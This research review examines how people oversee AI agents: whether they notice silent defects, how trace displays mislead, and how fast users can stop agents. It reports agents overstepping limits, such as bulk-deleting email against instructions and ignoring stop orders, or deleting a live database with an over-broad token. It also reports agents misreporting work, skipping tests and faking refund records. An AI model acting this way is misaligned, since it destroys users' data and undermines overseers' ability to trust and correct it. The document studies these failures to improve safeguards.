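When agents work together, a mistake can lie in the messages between them, which SAT was not designed to show. Suppose one agent reads the traveler's calendar, another finds a flight and a third pays for it. If the calendar agent passes on the wrong week, the other two can still display an accurate status and a sensible reason.

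### What builders of multi-agent systems want to see

Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 employees of one large technology company about what transparency means to them. Eight worked in technical roles and five in roles such as product management and design. All had built a tool in which several language-model agents cooperate, and they used these tools in their daily work.

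The answers depended on who was supposed to benefit:

- **Developers** want to see the inner workings so that they can find faults. One participant wanted to know at every moment what an agent knows when it makes a decision, because errors can enter there.
- **Users** need to know what the system can and cannot do, and whether it works. One participant remarked that companies usually list what a product can do and very rarely what it can't.
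- **Auditors** and others responsible for compliance need to trace how an answer came about and which data went into it.

Naik and colleagues point out that these needs can conflict. Details that help a developer may overwhelm a user, and a summary written for the user may leave out what an auditor needs. In the flight example, a developer would look for the message with the wrong week, the traveler would want to see the dates and refund terms, and the traveler's employer might ask who authorized the $368. A single display is unlikely to serve all three well, but the program could produce a separate view for each from the same record.

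Participants also disagreed about how to show agents' cooperation. One proposed matching the display to how the agents work, with a group chat if they converse and a flow diagram if they pass tasks along. Another objected that the interface does not have to be a chat just because agents talk to each other. A third had shown users the model's confidence in each reply and had considered letting them hide replies below a chosen level. If the model is overconfident, such a filter would let many wrong answers through, and users might trust those answers more because they passed.

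The paper's title comes from a participant's remark that transparency is crucial if a company is to rely on a system in the long term, but that people deciding whether to adopt one first want to see that it works. Another participant observed that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. Naik and colleagues recommend building in some transparency from the start and adding tools for investigating failures.

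These are the views of a few enthusiasts at one company, and their comments about ordinary users are partly guesswork. Some thought it was too early to design transparency for users at all. But their point about timing matters in practice for developers. If the calendar agent passed on the wrong week last Tuesday, a developer can find the mistake today only if the program saved that message when the agent sent it.

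## Whether users notice an agent's mistakes

An agent can make its goal clear and still get the job wrong. Suppose the agent on the shared drive announces that it will archive every file untouched for three years, creates the folder, moves 214 files and reports that it has finished. But the drive's connector lists files in batches of 500, and the agent's script requested only one batch, so it missed hundreds of old files. The announcement, the folder and the trace all look normal. A user who opens the archive will find only old files there, and would have to search for old files elsewhere to notice the mistake.

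A silent defect is a mistake that produces no error message, failed test or other warning. Readable intent does little to help users notice it, because the agent was trying to do the right thing.

### An experiment with silent defects

For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Several had accepted plausible output without much thought and realized this only when something went visibly wrong. One said that a reference to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". The researchers then designed an experiment to compare hidden and visible failures.

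The 36 participants all knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three, with a coding agent that edited the file directly. Participants had to run automatic checks before they handed in their work, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a silent defect that passed the checks, and one that visibly failed them, with a comment explaining the problem. Participants could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

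They readily dealt with the visible failures but repaired only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%):

| Task | Silent defect | Example that reveals it | Repaired | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a timetable | Also merges back-to-back classes | One class ends at 10:00 and the next starts at 10:00 | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Build attendance lists | Drops people from their second class | Someone attends two classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
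| Report the status of gym machines | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | The readings arrive out of order | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps a person's first listed request instead of their earliest | An earlier request appears further down | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Combine duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | Both spellings appear | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
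| Add up members' bills | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The repair rate ranged from 8% to 75%, so the overall figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Confidence hardly varied, and participants were about as sure of the timetable, which only one of them got right, as of the attendance lists or the gym machines. They spent 8.7 minutes on the timetable and 6.1 on the bills, so haste alone does not explain the low repair rate there.

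### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues used participants' messages, test runs and edits to trace how far each of the 71 cases got:

| Stage | Cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required checks | 65 | 92% |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 56% |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 49% |
| Recognized the defect | 30 | 42% |
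| Repaired it | 26 | 37% |

Participants repaired two more defects without a targeted check, which brings the total to 28.

Almost all participants did some extra checking, but in 23 cases the checks were only generic. When checking the bills, a participant might rerun the supplied example or ask the agent to "check" the code, and neither would necessarily reveal the missing refunds. A test with a cancelled charge is more specific but still misses them. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund reveals the defect, because the balance should be zero and isn't.

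Even then, the participant had to interpret the result. In five cases, output that revealed the defect was on the screen, but the participant did not realize what it meant. In four others, the participant recognized the defect but failed to fix it.

What participants chose to test seems to have mattered most. They repaired the defect in 26 of 40 cases (65%) when they checked a risk specific to the task, and in 2 of 31 (6%) when they didn't. Skill may explain part of this gap, since better programmers probably choose better tests and are also better at repairs.

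One participant noticed that the supplied example for the tags never mixed upper and lower case, tried mixing them and found the defect. Another ran the available tests and assumed the solution was correct when they passed. A third copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle unusual cases. Having the agent write tests can work, but the user has to know what those tests leave out, because an agent that omitted refunds from the program may also leave them out of the tests.

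If the user asks a generic question about the shared drive, such as "Is the archive right?", the agent could look only in the archive and answer yes. Asking it to list every file outside the archive that nobody has touched for three years would reveal the missing batches, provided it searched the whole drive this time.

### Confidence, care and experience

Participants left 43 silent defects in the code and rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of them (79%). Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had repaired the defect. After the first round, they saw how their three solutions had performed, but this did not significantly change their confidence in the second round.

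Participants repaired 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They made extra checks about as often as before but recognized the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. Some of this improvement may not carry over to everyday work, because participants had just learned that the agent's code could contain hidden errors. One suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly.

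Participants were better at judging how carefully they had checked. They rated their thoroughness at 4.14 out of 5 when they repaired the defect and 3.49 when they did not. The sixteen people who repaired one silent defect and missed the other felt, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they repaired. But participants gave these ratings after finishing the task, and finding a defect may itself make people feel thorough.

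An observer would also have trouble telling who was checking well. When participants repaired a defect, they spent 62% of their time without typing, compared with 43% when they left it in place, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Software that treated inactivity as inattention would tend to interrupt the wrong people. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish the two cases. Participants took 10.8 minutes when they repaired the defect and 5.8 when they did not, but the longer time includes the repair itself.

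Programming skill helped users repair silent defects. Beginners repaired 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The skill gap is a problem for people who use an agent because they cannot do the work themselves, since they may not know which cases to test.

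### After a visible failure

A visible failure seems to make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when the agent produced one correct solution in between.

This fits the interviews and older research on automation, in which people monitor a machine less closely while it performs well. But the 11 cases came from only six people, and two more repairs would have raised the repair rate from 9% to 27%. In those cases, the silent defect was also always the last task of the round, so tiredness may have contributed. The difference remained significant after adjustment for task difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. Overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after the round's visible failure.

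If the effect is real, a user may briefly read the rest of an agent's report more carefully after the agent admits it could not move a locked file. The effect of a warning at the start of a long run would probably wear off before the user reviews the result.

### Why a reasonable process reassures

Programmers can check an agent's code by running it, but someone who asks an agent to look something up on the web may have only the answer and a trace of how the agent found it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm, to examine how well people can check such answers.

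The research began with the product's ordinary trace. Participants ran three tasks at once, as they might at work. Among completed attempts, the person and the agent together got 1 of 9 pizza orders wrong, 5 of 10 recipe collections, and 10 of 12 calculations of how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but decided to trust it anyway. In the pizza task, a participant read in the trace that the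 agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

Most participants found the trace wordy, repetitive or hard to relate to what they wanted to know. The researchers therefore made three shorter displays by hand and had people judge answers that the agent had already produced:

| Display | Content | Correct judgments of wrong answers | Correct judgments of right answers | Average time |
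|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A short justification of the answer, linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The flowchart, which shows the most about the process, did worst on wrong answers. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps were logical or much like what they would have done themselves. For the aquarium, sensible steps would be to open the website, find the prices, multiply them by four visits and compare the total with the price of the annual pass. These steps would still seem sensible if the agent guessed one of the prices.

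Bayes' rule helps explain why such a process is so reassuring. A box labeled "Find the youth price" strongly suggests that the agent was trying to calculate the family's savings, but it gives almost no evidence that the agent succeeded, because an agent that guessed the price could show the same box as one that found it. A user who treats evidence about the goal as evidence about the result will become more confident in the result without good reason.

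Users can still notice a missing step by looking at the agent's process. One participant caught an error because they saw that the agent had skipped a required check of whether a reviewer had a child. People who used the specification felt cut off from the context and opened the original trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation display.

The comparison is exploratory. Each display came with its own tasks, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. Each display also had only 23 judgments of wrong answers, of which 9, 12 and 15 were correct for the three displays. After the study had begun, the researchers decided to also accept "insufficient information" as a correct judgment for some tasks.

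### Stating requirements and assumptions

The researchers then added the requirements and assumptions to the original trace. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text or screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half with the plain trace and half with the new display. Half of the answers were wrong.

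The table gives effect sizes, which are differences between two averages divided by the typical spread of the measurements. By the cutoffs the researchers used, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Measure | Plain trace | New display | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken to identify a wrong answer correctly | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
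| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The new display seems to have helped participants find errors faster, although the confidence interval includes no effect. It did not help them find more errors, since the reported averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The small gain in accuracy came from two right answers that participants had rejected with the plain trace. When participants missed an error, they were more confident with the new display.

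The check marks may be one reason. The researchers placed them by hand but based them on the agent's trace, so a requirement got a green check mark even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. Such a check mark repeats the agent's report in a more convincing form. One participant remarked that the display seemed "100% confident".

On the shared drive, the agent might put a check mark next to "All files untouched for three years are in the archive" because its script ended without an error. The check mark would be much stronger evidence if a separate program had searched the drive and found no old files outside the archive. A display could label the first case "reported by the agent" and the second "checked: 0 old files left".

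Seeing an agent's assumptions may help users more in practice than this experiment could show. Each task had one accepted answer, whereas in everyday use the right answer can depend on facts only the user knows, such as whether a family lives in Washington State. Participants expected assumptions to help them more in their own work. They could also use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which few people would do for a routine request. This may have reduced the difference between the displays.

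Stating requirements helps only if the user can tell when one is wrong. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result. The programmers saw working functions with assertions written by a language model and judged whether each assertion was correct.

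Participants correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which means they approved about half of the incorrect assertions. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 for both kinds. One incorrect assertion was for a function that returns the numbers two lists have in common, each listed once. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function should return a single 1, but the assertion specified two.

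Explanations in ordinary language did not improve accuracy overall. Poor explanations led to less accurate judgments than good ones, and poor explanations raised confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no explanation. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models would probably write fewer incorrect ones, but readers may have just as much trouble spotting those that remain. People may do better with everyday checklists, because a requirement such as "includes the youth price" is easier to understand than a line of Python.

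Another approach is to let users inspect the evidence directly. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) analyzed 96 runs of web agents and found that only 3 of the 12 steps in an average run mattered for checking the answer. Its system picks out the pages behind those steps and reopens them with the agent's search terms and filters in place. If the agent was supposed to find the cheapest apartment in Detroit but searched the wrong location, the user can see the mistake and correct the search on the spot.

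In a study with 14 people, the system reduced time and effort on the tasks that participants completed correctly. The comparison excludes the tasks they got wrong, so it does not show that people catch more errors. Reopened pages also cannot show what the agent never looked at. On the shared drive, the user would see the first batch of files but not the missing ones. The word "all" in a requirement might at least prompt the user to ask how many files there are.

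### Failures that users expect to notice

A correct final answer does not mean that an agent behaved as its user wanted. To find out what else goes wrong, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, many of them about coding tools. They found 6,623 descriptions of failures in how an agent carried out a task and sorted them into 23 types in seven groups:

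| Group | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Using time and resources badly | 29.0% | Runs for half an hour and produces nothing |
| Departing from instructions or the plan | 26.8% | Rewrites a whole project when told to fix two errors |
| Misreporting | 17.3% | Reports that it has written a file that is actually empty |
| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | Uploads changes to a shared server without asking |
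| Poor social judgment | 6.8% | Reverses a well-supported conclusion because the user doubts it |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | Shows a user a stranger's address |
| Gaming the goal | 1.9% | Skips the failing tests so that the rest pass |

They then asked 73 experienced users about these failures. Each person read descriptions of five types, with a realistic scenario for each, and rated how serious each failure was and how easy it was to notice. People who had experienced a failure rated that experience, and the others imagined it happening to them.

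The types that people considered more serious also tended to be those they considered harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 between the two rankings). Those that were both serious and hard to notice included:

- bypassing a security control;
- taking a consequential step without asking;
- giving helper agents more authority than the user allowed;
- misreporting what the agent had done.

Flattery and excessive agreement appear in the agent's reply, where the user can hardly miss them. Of the 16 people who rated flattery, 13 had experienced it, compared with 5 of the 17 who rated bypassing a security control.

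These figures do not measure how often users notice each failure, because people can report only the failures they have discovered. The figure of 5 of 17 may be low because agents seldom bypass controls or because users seldom find out. Anyone who missed a failure would have answered as if it had never happened, which could also explain why people who had experienced a failure rated it about half a point easier to notice than those who only thought it plausible.

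Experience may not help users remember what to look for, either. Before seeing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 users could describe a specific failure of the kind under study. Together they described only 14 of the 23 types, and none mentioned flattery.

In one of the scenarios, a failure stayed hidden among normal-looking results. An agent was processing customer refunds when the company changed the keys to its payment system. The agent got errors and began editing the refund records in the database instead of issuing refunds. The records showed refunds that customers had never received, and the user discovered this only in a routine audit. A trace of the edited records would have been accurate, but the user would have had to compare the records with actual payments to find the problem.

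Many participants said they would respond to misreporting by checking the agent's work by hand. One now reads the changes to each file instead of trusting the agent's summary. Mittal and colleagues recommend, but did not test, organizing the trace around what the user asked for and adding evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots. The experiment with check marks suggests that organizing the trace this way without adding such evidence could make users more confident without helping them catch more errors.

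### Small samples, planted errors and short tasks

Most studies of displays are too small to show which is best. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 people in each study, and *AgentGUI* (2026), which compared an interface for following long runs with an ordinary dashboard, had eight. With so few people, the confidence interval for accuracy in the check mark experiment runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain. The finding that people confidently accept plausible mistakes is better supported, because it recurs in experiments with 36 and 86 programmers on different tasks.

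Planted errors let researchers know exactly what participants missed, but they may also affect how closely participants look. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, a third of the solutions had silent defects and another third failed visibly. People who expect an agent to be right almost every time will probably look less closely. On the other hand, participants had less at stake than in their own projects, as did the testers who refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands at permission prompts. One participant said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check more in serious work. The 39% could therefore be too high or too low.

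Short tasks probably make checking easier, since a participant can read a single function in full but not a change across thirty files. But the experiment also ended as soon as participants handed in their code. In real use, the owner of the timetable might notice a week later that two classes have merged into one. Someone may still find a defect that was missed during review, either before or after it does much harm.

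Public records show that undetected mistakes also happen outside the laboratory. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 695 reported incidents. In 152, nobody noticed an error before it affected later work or other people, and in 114 of those, a person was involved in each contribution the AI made. The consulting firm Deloitte, for example, delivered an A$440,000 report to the Australian government with invented references and a made-up quotation from a judge. An academic outside the firm found them after publication.

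These counts don't measure how common such mistakes are, because they include only incidents that somebody discovered and reported. But a defect can spread far before anyone notices it. An agent from the company Lovable wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it let in the people it should have kept out. More than 170 applications went online with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. Opening a private page without logging in should have revealed the flaw.

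## Whether users can stop or correct an agent in time

A user who notices an agent's mistake may still be too late to prevent the damage. They have to notice it, decide what to do and stop the agent, all before the action takes lasting effect:

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time until lasting effect

Suppose an agent deletes two messages a second from an inbox. Its user needs 20 seconds to notice and another 10 to decide and stop it, and loses 60 messages. If the email service delayed each deletion by just over 30 seconds, and stopping the agent cancelled the pending deletions, the user would lose none.

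The delay works only if the user can see which messages are about to be deleted. If messages stayed on the screen unmarked until the delay ended, the user would notice the deletions 30 seconds later than before and still lose 60 messages. The service therefore has to mark each message as soon as the agent asks to delete it.

Readable intent also helps users notice mistakes sooner. If the agent announces the deletions 20 seconds before it starts, and the user needs 20 seconds to register the announcement, the loss falls from 60 messages to 20. But an announcement doesn't help a user who is away from the screen, and in an hour the agent would delete 7,200 messages. Some users never notice a mistake at all, as the experiments with silent defects showed.

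Some actions also can't be interrupted partway to limit the damage. When one command deletes a whole database, the user loses all the data in it unless they stop the command before it runs.

### Who is watching

Few users seem to watch an agent while it works. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. They found four kinds of oversight work:

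- **A priori control:** setting limits before the agent starts, such as a list of things it may never delete.
- **Co-planning:** working out a plan with the agent and dividing the task into small parts.
- **Real-time monitoring:** watching the agent as it runs and stepping in when necessary.
- **Post hoc review:** checking and correcting the finished work.

Participants talked most about reviewing finished work and rarely monitored an agent in real time. Most never made a point of reading its reasoning, and the others only glanced at it. They tended to suspect a problem when a run took unusually long or a conversation took too many turns. These signs appear late, and a mistake made quickly doesn't produce them.

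Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that people saw little need to watch the agent because they gave it small tasks, which it finished quickly. Reviewing code afterwards is often enough, since a developer can discard bad edits before anyone uses them. But later review can't undo a message that the agent has already sent. When review would come too late, a list of forbidden deletions is safer if software enforces it, because it then doesn't depend on anyone's reaction time.

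The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 participants worked at the researchers' own company, so other users may behave differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has much broader data from Claude Code. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

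Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more corrections. New users had less reason to interrupt because, by default, Claude Code asked them to approve each action.

The interruption rate doesn't show whether people stepped in soon enough. In 32% of interruptions, they supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic's list of five common reasons doesn't have a separate category for preventing damage, though some of the corrections may have prevented it.

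The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In a turn of that length, a user who needs 30 seconds to react can interrupt a mistake only if it begins in the first 15 seconds. Long turns leave more time to react, but the user is more likely to be doing something else. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

The agent can also stop by itself. If it recognizes a risky step and stops before taking it, the user doesn't have to react in time. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice of approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting.

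Most actions don't require such care. In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would still take about four irreversible ones on average.

### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat messages. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, lost control of one while it was working on her email. Her posts, as quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, and the account in Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* give this sequence:

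1. For weeks, Yue used the agent on a small test inbox without trouble.
2. She asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".
3. The real inbox was so large that it filled the model's context window, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. The program compressed the earlier text to make room, a step called compaction, and the instruction to wait was lost.
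4. The agent began deleting emails in bulk.
5. Yue told it to stop, twice and in different words, but it carried on.
6. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and ended its processes by hand.

The public evidence comes mainly from Yue, including her screenshots of her orders to stop, which Krebs on Security (2026) describes. She attributes the lost instruction to compaction. She had also deleted instructions telling the agent to be proactive, and thought she might have missed one.

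Nothing warned Yue that the agent no longer had its instruction to wait. She had no reason to look for a warning, because the same arrangement had worked for weeks. She learned of the problem only when it began deleting messages, too late to save the first ones. The agent then ignored her orders to stop.

According to Tom's Hardware, readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to the plain message "stop". If so, an order worded differently would have reached the model only as more text to interpret. A person in a hurry can't be expected to remember the right word. A stop button in the chat would be safer, provided the program running the agent acts on it directly, without going through the model.

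The button also has to work wherever the user is. In the example with two deletions a second, a user who needs 10 seconds to press the button would lose 60 messages, while one who needs a minute to reach another computer would lose 160.

Afterwards, the agent apologized and saved the approval rule in a memory file, which compaction does not affect. This makes the rule harder to lose, but it still works only if the model follows it. If the agent had not had permission to delete, losing the rule would have done no harm.

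### The PocketOS database deletion

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies and kept its database with the hosting company Railway. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted that database in about nine seconds. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports the account of PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane.

The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which developers use for testing. When it had a problem with its login credentials, it decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's computer that gave it control of the whole account. It used the token to send a deletion command to Railway's API, which lets programs give the service instructions.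 The volume held the live database, and Railway carried out the command without asking for confirmation.

Nobody could realistically have read the command, understood it and stopped it within nine seconds. Even if the agent had announced the deletion beforehand, that might not have helped. When Crane questioned it afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. Models' explanations of their own behavior are not very reliable, but this one fits the events. If it is right, the agent would have announced something like "I'm deleting the staging volume", which would have sounded harmless. A warning that the volume contained live data would have had to come from Railway's system.

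Railway already had a safeguard that would have given Crane time to react, but it did not cover deletions by agents working through the API. A volume deleted through Railway's website stayed recoverable for 48 hours, while a deletion through the API took effect at once. A Railway employee explained this difference to another customer in *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a volume lost on April 13.

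Railway recovered the data from separate backups it keeps for disasters such as a data center fire. The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable too. Crane described 30 hours of disruption, but Railway took only 30 minutes to restore the data once he reached its chief executive. A customer without a backup, or without a post that millions of people read, might have waited longer or lost the data permanently.

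An automated check can act when a person wouldn't have time to, because it reviews commands before they run, although it can misjudge them. Anthropic describes a long session in which its own agent tried to end processes on about two thousand pods (small units of running software) and had queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors. The automated check in Claude Code flagged the commands before they ran.

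### Mistakes that agents correct themselves

Stopping an agent at the first sign of trouble has a drawback too, because the agent may be about to fix the problem. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,259 recorded runs of agents on computer and web tasks. Two language models marked the errors and three researchers checked every one. The agents corrected 725 of the 1,403 errors without outside help.

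| | Desktop and browser tasks | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,202 | 201 |
| Share the agent corrected | 54.8% | 32.8% |
| Median number of steps to correct an error | 2 | 3 |
| Longest correction | 78 steps | 48 steps |

In one run, an agent searching for a flight selected the browser's address bar by mistake and typed the departure airport there. It recognized the problem on the next step and reopened the airline's website three steps later. A user who had stepped in immediately would have saved only a few steps.

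If someone had stopped the agent at every error in the first group of tasks, more than half of those stops would have been unnecessary. A stop can delay the work by more than a few seconds. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that redirecting a running agent didn't get it back on track, so the developer had to stop it, change the prompt and start again.

The correction rate depends on the model. On tasks where all three models in the first group made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 64.4% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 43.8%. The web runs all used a different model and a different type of agent, so their lower rate may have little to do with the web.

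Waiting two or three steps would therefore avoid many needless interruptions. But the medians include only errors that the agent eventually corrected. If an error is still there after five or six steps, the agent may never correct it. Correcting only some errors was of little use. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they corrected all their errors, 18.0% when they corrected some and 20.6% when they corrected none. The 60.0% may partly reflect easier tasks, where errors are probably also easier to fix.

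Duan and colleagues counted an error as corrected when it no longer stood in the way of the task. An agent can retype an airport in the right field, but it can't take back an email it has sent. The agent's next action therefore matters more than the number of steps since the error. A user can wait while everything the agent is about to do is reversible, and should step in before the first action that can't be undone.

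Duan and colleagues also built a program that predicts, when an error occurs, whether the agent will correct it. Depending on the model, the program identified between 59% and 75% of the errors that the agent did not correct, and about 70% of its warnings were right. It could spare users some interruptions during harmless work, but it would be a poor safeguard for a database because it would miss at least a quarter of the errors that persist. The researchers did not test any interventions, so it is unknown whether stepping in after a warning would have prevented the task from failing.

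### Gaining time through delays and undo

Users can't become much faster, but designers can give them more time. They can do this in several ways, shown here for a deletion:

| Method | What happens to the deletion | When it becomes final | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged changes | It joins a list of proposed changes | When someone applies the list | The user applies it without reading, or the agent applies it |
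| Delay | The service schedules it for later | When the delay ends | Nobody looks in time |
| Undo | The service carries it out but keeps the old data | When the service discards the old data | Other people have already acted on the change |
| Backup | The data is gone, but a copy exists elsewhere | When the copy is gone too | The copy is out of date, or the agent deletes it as well |

Railway uses several of these methods. Its website collects changes to a project, shows how they differ from the current version and lets the user discard any of them before they take effect. After the PocketOS incident, the company extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and deletions of backups. Abdelwahab describes the approach as making destructive actions slow and recovery fast.

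Delaying each action usually adds less time to a job than slowing the agent down. If the agent in the inbox example deleted one message every ten seconds, the user would lose only three before stopping it, but clearing 2,000 messages would take more than five and a half hours. A 30-second delay on each deletion would let the user save every message, and it would make the whole job only 30 seconds longer because the delays overlap.

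The right length for a deletion delay depends on when somebody will next check. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on Friday, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday afternoon, and a team that returns on Monday morning is too late to cancel the deletion. The service could send a message when the delay begins, or pause the countdown over the weekend.

Delays are especially useful for email, because sending a message can't be undone. Some email programs hold a message for a few seconds after the user clicks "Send". That is long enough for people who spot their own typing mistake, but an agent's user may not be looking at the screen. Holding every message for an hour would make the agent useless for urgent replies. A designer could instead hold only messages to people the user has never written to, and send replies to colleagues at once.

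A delay must also apply however the agent reaches the service. A company may put its safeguards on its website because people mostly use that, but agents often use the API. The agent must also be unable to end the delay itself. Crane wanted destructive actions to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, and suggested a text message or an email. An email wouldn't be enough if the agent can read the user's inbox.

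Narrower permissions can remove the need for users to react. Railway offers tokens that work for only one project, or one environment within it. The agent's command to delete the live database would have failed if its token had been limited to staging. The user had created a token for the whole account, and Abdelwahab admits that Railway's process made this the easiest choice.

### Recovering from harm

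When it is too late to stop an action, the agent may be able to help repair the damage. Suppose an agent installs what looks like a routine software update, but criminals have tampered with it and the computer starts taking part in an attack on other machines. The agent could disconnect the computer from the network, restore it from a backup, or wipe the disk and reinstall everything. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* to argue that the agent needs to know what kind of repair people want.

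They first had 20 people with programming skills compare recovery plans and explain their choices. From the answers, they drew up eight criteria:

- how completely the plan deals with the harm;
- how closely it keeps to the problem;
- how likely it is to work;
- how quickly someone can carry it out;
- whether it prevents the problem from happening again;
- whether it avoids new harm;
- how well it informs the people affected;
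- how far it respects the user's choices.

They then collected 1,130 judgments in which people rated two plans on these criteria and picked the better one. People generally preferred quick, narrowly targeted repairs, even if these were less thorough or did less to prevent a repeat. Speed mattered more in a scenario about routing city traffic, while consulting and informing the user mattered more in one about mental health support.

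People often disagreed about the same pair of plans. For 130 pairs that two people judged independently, agreement was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues attribute this to real differences in values, but careless rating or confusion about the scenarios could also explain some of it. Either way, an agent that follows the average preference will often choose a repair that its own user wouldn't have chosen.

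To test whether the judgments could improve recovery, the researchers built BackBench, a set of 50 tasks that start after an agent has caused harm on a Linux computer. In one, the agent has posted a spreadsheet with sensitive employee data in a public chat channel instead of the accounting team's private one. A good recovery deletes the message, checks who can open the spreadsheet, posts it in the right channel and tells the people concerned.

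The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, considered ten recovery plans for each task, and a small model trained on the judgments chose one. Human raters compared complete recoveries, and from their choices the researchers estimated that people would prefer this agent's recovery to the unaided model's 67% of the time. The figure was 61% when another model chose the plan using the written criteria. Both methods helped more when the agent had 15 steps than when it had 50.

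These figures measure which of two recoveries people preferred, not how often the agent repaired the harm. The agent also started with the information that something had gone wrong, whereas in practice somebody would first have to notice. Some damage may also be irreversible. Deleting the message with the employee data doesn't help if colleagues have already read it, which is one reason speed matters.

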